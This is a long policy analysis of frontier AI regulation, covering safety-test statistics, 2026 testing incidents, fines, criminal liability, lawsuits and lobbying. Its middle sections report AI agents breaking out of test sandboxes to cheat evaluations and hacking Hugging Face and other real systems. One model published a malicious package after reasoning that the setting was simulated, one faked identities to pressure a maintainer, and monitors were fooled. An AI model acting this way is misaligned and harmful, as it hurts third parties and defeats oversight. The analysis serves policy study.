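According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), developers and operators would have to manage risks more closely and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and guidance to reduce the cost of complying. Some industries would also get "sandboxes", where companies can try new products under supervision and with more tolerance for mistakes.

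Rules for the whole life cycle could close the largest gap in the present system by covering models before anyone offers them to the public, but the phrase "whole life cycle" doesn't guarantee this. The existing standard already runs from the collection of training data to updates after launch, but it deals almost entirely with content. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, and regulators have used it mostly for content. Wang did not say whether companies would have to test for dangerous abilities.

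The duty to disclose incidents would be a clearer change. Companies must already report illegal content and illegal use of their services, but the Interim Measures have no separate procedure for a model that escapes a test or enters another company's systems. The duty's effect would depend on whether companies had to tell the public or only the government, and whether it covered models still in development.

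## What safety tests can and cannot show

Every law that requires tests, from China's filing rules to the EU's AI Act, depends on tests being able to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. Tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous skill than at showing that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a practice network has the skill, but one that fails may be harmless, or the testers may have given it too little time or explained the task badly. Yet testing laws rely mostly on clean results, because those let a release go ahead.

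### What each kind of test measures

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do, including things it might refuse to do for a customer, so testers usually switch off its safeguards. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR couldn't establish a limit without writing harder tasks. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, a judgment that also drew on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

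A safeguard test measures how easily someone can get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. In September 2025, CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This result is enough to show that the DeepSeek model is easy to misuse. For the American models, it shows only that they resisted one well-known trick, and attackers could try others.

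Novice trials come closest to measuring the harm itself, because they compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use chatbots and the internet completed the core steps, as did five of the 76 who could use only the internet. This is reassuring about the models of that time, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and developers had released better models before the results came out.

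Tests of conduct examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, such as whether it deceives its operators or exceeds its instructions. They are the hardest tests to interpret because, while a single success shows that a model has an ability, good conduct in one situation is weak evidence of good conduct in another. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a problem that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its own assessment.

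Alder, the imaginary model that might help a novice make a nerve agent, would need all of these tests. A capability test could show whether Alder can answer questions about the chemistry correctly, a safeguard test could show whether the public can get those answers, and a novice trial could show whether they would help an untrained person make the agent. Alder could pass all of these tests and still break into a hospital database, because they don't measure its conduct.

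### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, since the testers may have been lucky. If the trials are independent and the model fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before that chance falls to 5%:

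(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures.

| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Possible failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
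| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true number of failures may be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 300,000. That uncertainty matters little if the failure is a wrong recipe and a great deal if it is a working plan for a weapon. The calculation also assumes that the billion uses resemble the trials. Most people never ask a chatbot about weapons, so a failure rate measured only on questions about weapons can't be applied to all conversations.

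A sample of test runs can easily miss a rare failure. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, a model had broken into real organisations' systems. A random sample of 10,000 of the runs would have had roughly a 65% chance of including none of the six.

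Four of the six failures also came from a single exercise, in which the fictional target company happened to share its name with a real website. Failures cluster like this because they depend on the situation, so the trials aren't really independent. Testers could have completed ten thousand clean runs of other exercises and learned almost nothing about that one.

The bound greatly understates the risk from deliberate attackers, who search for rare failures that ordinary users would only run into by accident. If each varied attempt has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 2,300 attempts and a 95% chance after 10,000. Software can make that many attempts quickly. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it and share it, and the safeguards will then fail nearly every time for the people who have it. A developer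 that monitors for repeated attempts can block the account, which is a reason to test the monitoring along with the model.

When expert testers attack a model the way a criminal would, they learn much more from each attempt than they would from random sampling. But they can't estimate what percentage of the model's weaknesses remain undiscovered, because nobody knows what share of the possible attacks they have tried.

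### When the test itself does harm

In 2026, several tests harmed third parties. In one, OpenAI models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models did this to cheat on the evaluation. The escape also spoiled the measurement, because a model that steals the answers can score well without the skill being tested.

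Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool the company used to monitor its security. Meta has said its models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

Anthropic's models could get out more easily. The company had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Mythos 5 went furthest. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and needed an email address to open an account. It looked for money for a phone number and failed, but then found a free email service and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and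 Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because it took a calendar date in 2026 as proof that the setting was staged.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which is how far a model's conduct matches what its developer intends. Two months later, it concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had read the evidence about whether the internet was real in whatever way let it continue. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious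 because they had never included an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

Anthropic has since built such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The lower rate is an improvement, but the newer models always stated first, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would act in a real case.

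Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar incident that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

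| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The other five models had no failures in 44 combined runs, but by the formula above, that result is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 7%, even if all five behaved alike. The setup also encouraged rule-breaking in some runs, because faulty instructions led agents to think they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its limits. However, agents also broke the rules in runs where the instructions were sound.

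Sealing a test off from the internet makes it safer, but the test can then underrate a model that would do better with online tools, as a real attacker's would. AISI now wants staff to justify internet access each time and is building monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. In July, its staff stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, but by then the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. But even automated monitoring can miss an attack. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

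A law that orders developers or officials to test dangerous models without safeguards will produce more of these situations. It should therefore set security rules for the tests and require testers to report what goes wrong, even if nobody is hurt.

### Low risk, weakly proved

METR has made the most thorough public attempt to judge a company's safety case. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It first claimed that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, then addressed how likely they are to have hidden harmful tendencies, and finally whether monitoring and other barriers would stop them.

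Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, but that version included examples that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

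A model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe can reasonably be released, because it is safe whatever its tendencies. But this argument will stop applying as models become more capable, and the case for safety will have to rest increasingly on tests of conduct, which are the least reliable kind, and on barriers that METR already doubts. This change may come soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR also judged the risk from the July models to be low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

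METR's position is awkward for anyone writing an approval law, because the decision would depend on who bears the burden of proof. An official who agreed with Jurkovic and colleagues that the evidence was inadequate would have to refuse the July models if the company must show that its model is safe, but allow them if the state must show that a model is dangerous, even though the reviewers' best guess about the risk is the same in both cases. METR had raised the same difficulty about the previous edition, from February, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It accepted that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

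Some of the best evidence about a model's safety is also available only after its release. In March, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6 and based part of its confidence on the weeks of public use without a major incident. A system that requires approval before release would not have that evidence unless it first allowed a limited release, perhaps a closely monitored one to a few thousand customers. A limited release would do little to prevent a harm that one determined user could cause.

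### What testers can do in 30 or 45 days

The June executive order offers officials up to 30 days with a model, and Senator Warner proposed 45. Thirty days is about 21 working days, about twice the ten days of access that Anthropic gave METR (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 in the summer. In that time METR ran a small number of its own tests and relied mainly on what the company supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

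A novice trial takes months to recruit for and run, so officials who first see a model 45 days before release will have to judge it without one. They could run a trial on an earlier version and assume that the new model helps novices at least as much.

Agent tests fit into the window, but only in small numbers. The runs in which Anthropic's models broke out lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. At 20 hours each, 10,000 runs would require about 280 copies of the test environment running continuously for 30 days. A government could pay for that, but finding people to read the results is harder. If an expert spent an hour on each run, reading them all would take about 60 experts 30 days, or 40 experts 45 days. Software can do the first reading, as it did for Anthropic, but that first search missed a fourth break-in, which the company found only in August.

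Few governments have such teams. Britain's institute is the best equipped. It began with £100 million, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, and tested over 30 models in its first two years. Congress allowed its American counterpart, now CAISI, up to $10 million for 2024. Both can ask developers for help and run many tests over an ordinary connection to the company's servers, which is cheap but lets the company see the questions. The classified benchmark in the June order requires either computers that are secure enough for state secrets and powerful enough to run a frontier model, or a way to hide the questions from the developer hosting the model.

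Suppose five developers each submit three models a year. If each review takes 45 days, the 15 reviews add up to 675 days, so officials would have almost two under way at any time. If each takes 30 days, they would average a little over one. However, companies tend to release models in response to each other's launches, so an institute staffed for the average could easily receive four models in the same month.

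METR (2026) thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than testing each model at release. It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from agents those companies use internally, which a review tied to public release would miss. Regular assessments also spread the work over the year. They would suit a law on companies' safety practices better than an approval law, which requires an answer about a particular model by a particular date.

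### Who should do the testing?

Government testers can use secret information about weapons, and they don't need the developer's business. But they depend on ministers, who may want a national champion to launch its model on time. In countries without a legal right of access, they also depend on the developer's goodwill. Tests run by government employees can also be unsafe, as the British incident showed.

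Auditors paid by the developer can grow in number as the market grows, without waiting for a budget, but they depend on a customer who can replace them. Unpaid testers can also depend on the developer. METR worked on Mythos 5.1 without pay, yet Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. For the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. Even an unpaid tester has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer if it wants to see the next model.

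Anthropic has tried to reduce this dependence. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, and announces that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. For the first large assessment under this arrangement, METR saw a great deal of private evidence on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep rivals from learning from it. That concern is legitimate, but the removal means readers must take METR's word for the conclusion.

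Under California's AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to the largest developers. A company could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator, and an evaluator who reported unwelcome findings would not lose the next contract. Assignment alone does not give the evaluator access, so the law would also have to say what the company must show. It would also have to let the evaluator send the full findings to officials, even when the public gets a shortened version. If developers paid into a common fund, as they will for New York's new office, the state could hire more evaluators without letting companies choose them.

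Independence matters most when the result is ambiguous. According to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's first account of its break-ins stressed the misconfigured connection, and the company repeated that reading in a letter to Congress before later walking it back. Anthropic corrected itself within two months and published the evidence against its earlier view, which many companies would not have done. But if an approval decision had been due in August, officials would have had only the milder account.

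### Why test at all?

Defenders of mandatory testing accept most of these limits but argue that an imperfect test can still be useful. Small tests find common failures easily. If a model takes a harmful action 30% of the time in some situation, ten runs will expose it more than 97% of the time. The worst cases of 2026 were of this sort. Mythos 5's conduct would have been obvious and frequent in the right exercise, but nobody had built one.

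Tests also improve through use. AISI found unexpected behaviour, changed its procedures and published what it learned. Anthropic added exercises modelled on its own failures and could then measure improvement in its newer models. If a government waited for a reliable science of testing before requiring tests, it would have fewer trained testers and fewer recorded failures to build that science from.

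Opponents fear that officials would endorse a dangerous model by passing it, and then be slow to admit the mistake. This is a fair objection to approval systems in which a pass ends the inquiry, but a weaker one if failing can block a release and passing does not protect the developer from later tests, lawsuits or recall. Under such a rule, a pass would mean only that testers had looked for certain dangers for a stated time and had not found them.

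## Fines, criminal liability and enforcement

A developer that skips a required test or hides a bad result can launch sooner than one that obeys. Whether it does so depends on how likely officials are to find out and what they can do in response. California and New York rely on fines against companies, and the European Union can also take a model off the market. Several American proposals would add prison terms, and campaigners have gone to court to stop frontier development.

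### What a fine costs a large developer

The table shows what a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, or about $3.4 million an hour, would owe under two state laws, the EU's AI Act, and S. 2938 (the Hawley-Blumenthal bill).

| Law or bill | Penalty | Cost to this developer | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.003% |
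| New York, reporting failures | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | $3 million | 0.01% |
| New York, no disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | $365,000 after a year | 0.001% |
| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | $365 million after a year | 1.2% |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | $900 million | 3% |

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is less than 20 minutes of revenue. The attorney general can charge several violations at once, but a false statement, a late incident report and a broken promise would together bring at most $3 million in fines. The law sets no fine for smaller developers that break its rules.

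According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's million-dollar penalties cover missing reports and inaccurate information. The EU figure is a maximum, and the European Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. S. 2938 sets a minimum penalty but no maximum. At that minimum, a violation would have to last 900 days to cost as much as the largest European fine.

None of these penalties would exceed the gain from a very profitable launch. Suppose again that releasing a model three months early earns a company an extra $2 billion. Ninety days at S. 2938's minimum would cost it $90 million, less than 5% of the gain. Even the full European fine would leave it $1.1 billion ahead. If the company thought it had a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion for the early release to lose money on average.

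Legislators can instead tie the fine to the cost of training the model. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have capped fines for the most serious violations at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and at 30% for repeat violations. For a training run that used $1 billion of computing power, those caps would be $100 million and $300 million. An order to withdraw the model is an even stronger penalty, because it takes away the profit that made the violation attractive. The EU's AI Office has that power, and California's AB 1 would create a similar one.

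### What makes a violation a crime

A criminal law has to define the forbidden act, the state of mind that makes a person guilty, and who can be held liable. The state of mind often decides the case. Suppose an executive releases Alder, the imaginary model, and it helps someone make a nerve agent. The executive acted knowingly if they were practically certain this would happen, recklessly if they saw a serious risk and went ahead anyway, and negligently if they missed a risk that a careful person would have seen. A few offences, mostly minor ones, require no guilty state of mind.

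American prosecutors can charge a company with a crime that an employee commits on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. Convicting a senior officer is harder, since prosecutors usually have to prove that the officer took part in the crime or knew about it. Under food and drug law, however, an officer who had the power to prevent a violation can be guilty of a misdemeanour even if they didn't know about the violation.

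Proposals for AI crimes mix three offences that raise quite different problems.

| Offence | What prosecutors would normally have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Someone told officials something important that they knew was untrue | Honest mistakes and ambiguous wording |
| Release without permission | Someone released a model that the law or an official had barred | Saying clearly which models the bar covers |
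| Causing harm | The release contributed to the harm, and the person foresaw the risk or should have | A customer or the model itself usually takes the last step |

The first offence largely exists already. Knowingly and wilfully lying to a federal agency about something important can bring up to five years in prison, even if the person was not required to speak to the agency. If Alder's developer knowingly sent CAISI a false test result, prosecutors would not need a new AI law to bring charges, even though the testing is voluntary. A dispute over ambiguous wording, like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, would be much harder to prosecute.

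### Could anyone go to prison under S. 2938?

S. 2938, a bill before the U.S. Congress, provides that a violator "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day". Nobody could go to prison for violating it, because a court can impose only the punishments that a statute authorises, and the bill authorises only fines.

S. 2938 is less clear about whether the fine itself is civil or criminal. Federal criminal laws typically use "shall be fined", while civil ones usually refer to a "civil penalty". But the bill doesn't require a guilty state of mind, name a prosecutor or court, or call the violation an offence. Drafters in Congress also use "fine" for civil penalties, as in an earlier Senate bill, S. 5616. A general federal statute lets the government sue for a civil fine when the law that created it doesn't specify how to collect it.

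The civil reading is therefore the better one, though a defendant could reasonably dispute it. A company might well prefer the criminal reading, because the government would then have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and a jury would have to decide how many days the violation lasted. In a civil case, the government would only have to show that the violation more likely than not occurred. Congress could settle the question by adding the word "civil".

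### Proposals with prison terms

Early versions of SB 1047 required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries two to four years in prison in California. Perjury requires a statement that the person knows to be false, so opponents were mostly wrong to warn that founders could go to jail for failing to predict how someone would misuse a model. They did have a point about what was being certified, since an officer would have been swearing partly to a judgment about safety, in a field where the tests are poor. Senator Wiener replaced the clause with civil penalties in August 2024.

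Two proposals from outside government that year also discussed criminal penalties. Gladstone AI, a consultancy that the US State Department had commissioned, suggested that officials consider jail time for publishing the weights of powerful models. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a bill that combined permits for the riskiest systems with civil and criminal liability.

The clearest offence is in S. 5616, a bill that Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in the U.S. Congress in December 2024. A developer would have had to test its model with a government-designed evaluation and submit the results. Officials could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model and prohibited its release if it posed poorly controlled chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. They would have had to explain their decision, and the company could have asked for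 a second review or appealed. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. Lesser failures would have brought a civil fine of up to $1 million a day.

Under that bill, it would have been clear whether an act was criminal, because the offence depended on a decision that officials had already given the company. But officials could have required tests only for the listed risks, so a model's tendency to escape its developer's control would have been covered only where it overlapped with one of them.

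Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who violate the ban, or attempt to, could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company.

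The bill also restricts less capable systems. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a federal charter. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

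The bill's hardest provision to apply is its ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the abilities to deceive humans, help design weapons and automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The sponsors themselves say that current models can hack into computers and automate research.

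The sponsors want to halt advanced AI development, so their bill has to cover current frontier models, although Reason treats this overlap as a flaw. The more serious problem is that the bill combines a vaguely defined trait, a recklessness standard and a long prison term. An engineer who asks an AI model to improve a training program can't easily tell whether the model is helping with research or has "the capacity to automate" it. That uncertainty could be acceptable under a civil order to stop, because the engineer would receive a warning before any punishment.

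Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The current bill uses the term once and never defines it, according to Reason. A narrower ban would have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from the ways developers already use AI in much of their research.

In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. A British bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would also ban dangerous AI, with large fines or imprisonment as possible penalties. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such private members' bills very rarely become law.

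### Does the threat of prison work?

Supporters of criminal penalties argue that companies treat fines as a cost of business. In 2012, for example, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion over conduct that included its marketing of several medicines. Three of those medicines had already brought in roughly nine times that amount in sales. A company can also reimburse an executive's fine, whereas an officer who might go to prison has a personal reason to delay a launch when the safety staff object.

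The threat of criminal punishment has to be believable to deter companies. In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading the public about the drug. They paid about $635 million in total, and none of the executives went to prison. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to federal felonies for later conduct, so a conviction without a prison term evidently had not reformed the company.

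Finance offers a closer parallel to SB 1047's perjury clause. Since 2002 the heads of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one can bring up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the offence is wilful. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under this law. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. Chief executives can often say that subordinates hid the truth, but having to sign a certificate at least forces them to ask questions first. Certification would work much better for facts, such as whether a company ran a test, than for predictions that a model is safe.

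Opponents of criminal penalties worry most about concealment. Companies can't withhold documents on the ground of self-incrimination, but individuals can refuse to testify on that ground, and staff who fear prosecution may avoid writing down their doubts. That would damage the incident reports on which most frontier AI laws depend. American aviation has a partial remedy, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system generally avoid a penalty, although the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could likewise spare people who report an incident quickly and reserve prison for those who hide one.

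The fear that talented researchers would leave the country is harder to assess. A narrow offence like the one in S. 5616 would apply only to the few people who decide on releases. The Sanders-Casar bill could apply to ordinary researchers and investors, and some of them might move. Some employees endorsed that bill, but they are not a typical sample.

Evidence from workplace safety suggests that the chance of getting caught matters at least as much as the punishment. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with similar ones they had not visited. Fines for safety violations are usually small, but injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable job losses. Johnson (2020) found that a single press release about a violator improved safety at nearby workplaces as much as 210 inspections.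 These studies weaken the claim that only ruinous penalties change behaviour, although bad publicity may affect frontier developers, which are few and closely watched, more or less than it affects a small factory.

Much of the detection of violations in AI will depend on employees. California protects some of them from retaliation, but its safety law pays no reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a single violation could not pass that threshold. Even 30% of that fine would be only $300,000, which is little to a researcher who risks a career and valuable shares. Larger fines would therefore help detection if a state shared them with whistleblowers.

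### Suing to stop development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a San Francisco court, seeking an order against further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Roll Call reports that the Alliance had declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar ban in September because it wanted "a more measured approach".

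Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database over the summer and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs accuse the defendant companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the community.

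California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs who have themselves lost money or property can seek a court order or the return of money, but not damages. The state's supreme court accepted in 2023 that diverting staff time to fight a practice can count as such a loss for an organisation, so the nonprofits have a way to sue. They would then have to persuade a judge, largely on the basis of harm that has not yet happened, to freeze an industry that Congress has chosen not to restrict. California courts have used nuisance law boldly before. Paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million over lead paint in old houses, but that case concerned a hazard that already existed.

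A narrower order seems more likely, perhaps one that requires monitoring or limits tests on the open internet. States are seeking such orders. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued the company in October, Claims Journal reports, mainly alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values. No existing test could show that, so the order would amount to a ban for now.

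After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may not have been the reason, since Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Sam Altman had backed an industry slowdown that month.

Lawsuits over past harm can cost far more than the fines in the safety laws. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one safety violation, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. Developers therefore have good reason to care about liability rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost its liability provisions after industry lobbying.

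An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer would qualify if it had published a transparency report and its own safety protocol, and had followed that protocol before release. A qualifying developer would owe victims nothing for harms caused by carelessness.

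### Developers abroad

New York's law covers developers that make their models available in the state, wherever they are based. S. 2938 applies to anyone who deploys a covered model in American interstate or foreign commerce. A Chinese company that sells access to American customers would have to take part in the bill's testing programme or face the daily fine.

Fines can be hard to collect from a foreign developer. A US court can seize bank accounts and property in the United States, but the developer may have none there. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so Chinese executives would have reason to fear prison only when they travel abroad. Officials could put more pressure on the American companies that process the developer's payments or rent it computing power, though they would need legal authority to do so. The EU and South Korea require many foreign developers to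 appoint a local representative, but that doesn't guarantee that the developer will pay.

None of these laws applies to a developer that stays entirely out of the country's market. MIRI, which supports S. 2938, wants the bill's plan for permanent oversight to explain how the United States would gain assurance about superintelligence projects abroad, most likely through international agreements with ways to verify compliance.

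### The enforcement record

In 2026, California's attorney general was the only state official who could have sought a penalty under a safety-plan law. His office would not say whether it was investigating the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The law's reporting rules did not cover that summer's break-ins. In Europe, the AI Office has so far sent questions but imposed no fines.

New York can't bring its first case before 2027, and that case may well be over a missing disclosure statement, which carries the state's smallest penalty, a daily fine. Officials can prove that violation by checking their own list, but in a case about a misleading risk assessment they would have to show what the company knew about its model.

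## How industry lobbying shapes the rules

The companies that would pay these fines also help decide their size. New York's legislature set a maximum fine of $30 million in 2025, then cut it to $3 million before the law took effect. Some critics say that companies weaken safety rules that would cost them money, while others say that the largest companies want strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Political scientists call both "regulatory capture", meaning that a rule serves the industry instead of the public.

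### Two opposite charges

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 elections, and says that corporations tend to get the policies they "bought and paid for". This could happen without bribery. A single requirement can cost a developer millions of dollars, so the developer hires people to follow every draft. The public may have more at stake in total, but few citizens will read a bill to protect their small share. Legislators also need someone to explain the technology, and the companies know it best.

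The second charge goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps newcomers out. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, applied this argument to AI: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers suspect Anthropic of seeking regulation for this reason.

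The two charges imply different lobbying. Companies that want weak rules are likely to ask legislators to remove duties from large developers. Companies that want to shut out rivals are likely to ask for low thresholds and fixed costs, and to resist exemptions for small firms. A company may also ask for a change because a draft rule is bad. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), therefore set a high standard of proof, asking critics to show what the public interest required, that the rule moved away from it, and that the industry deliberately caused the move.

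The thresholds in the American state laws are evidence against the charge that large AI developers support regulation to hold back start-ups. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, even though the law exempts most start-ups from its heaviest duties. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over other large developers, because it had already published a safety framework and would have less new work to do.

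### Lobbyists, research and staff

Federal lobbying is the easiest channel to measure. Lobbyists in Washington received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The table lists company totals from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

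| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

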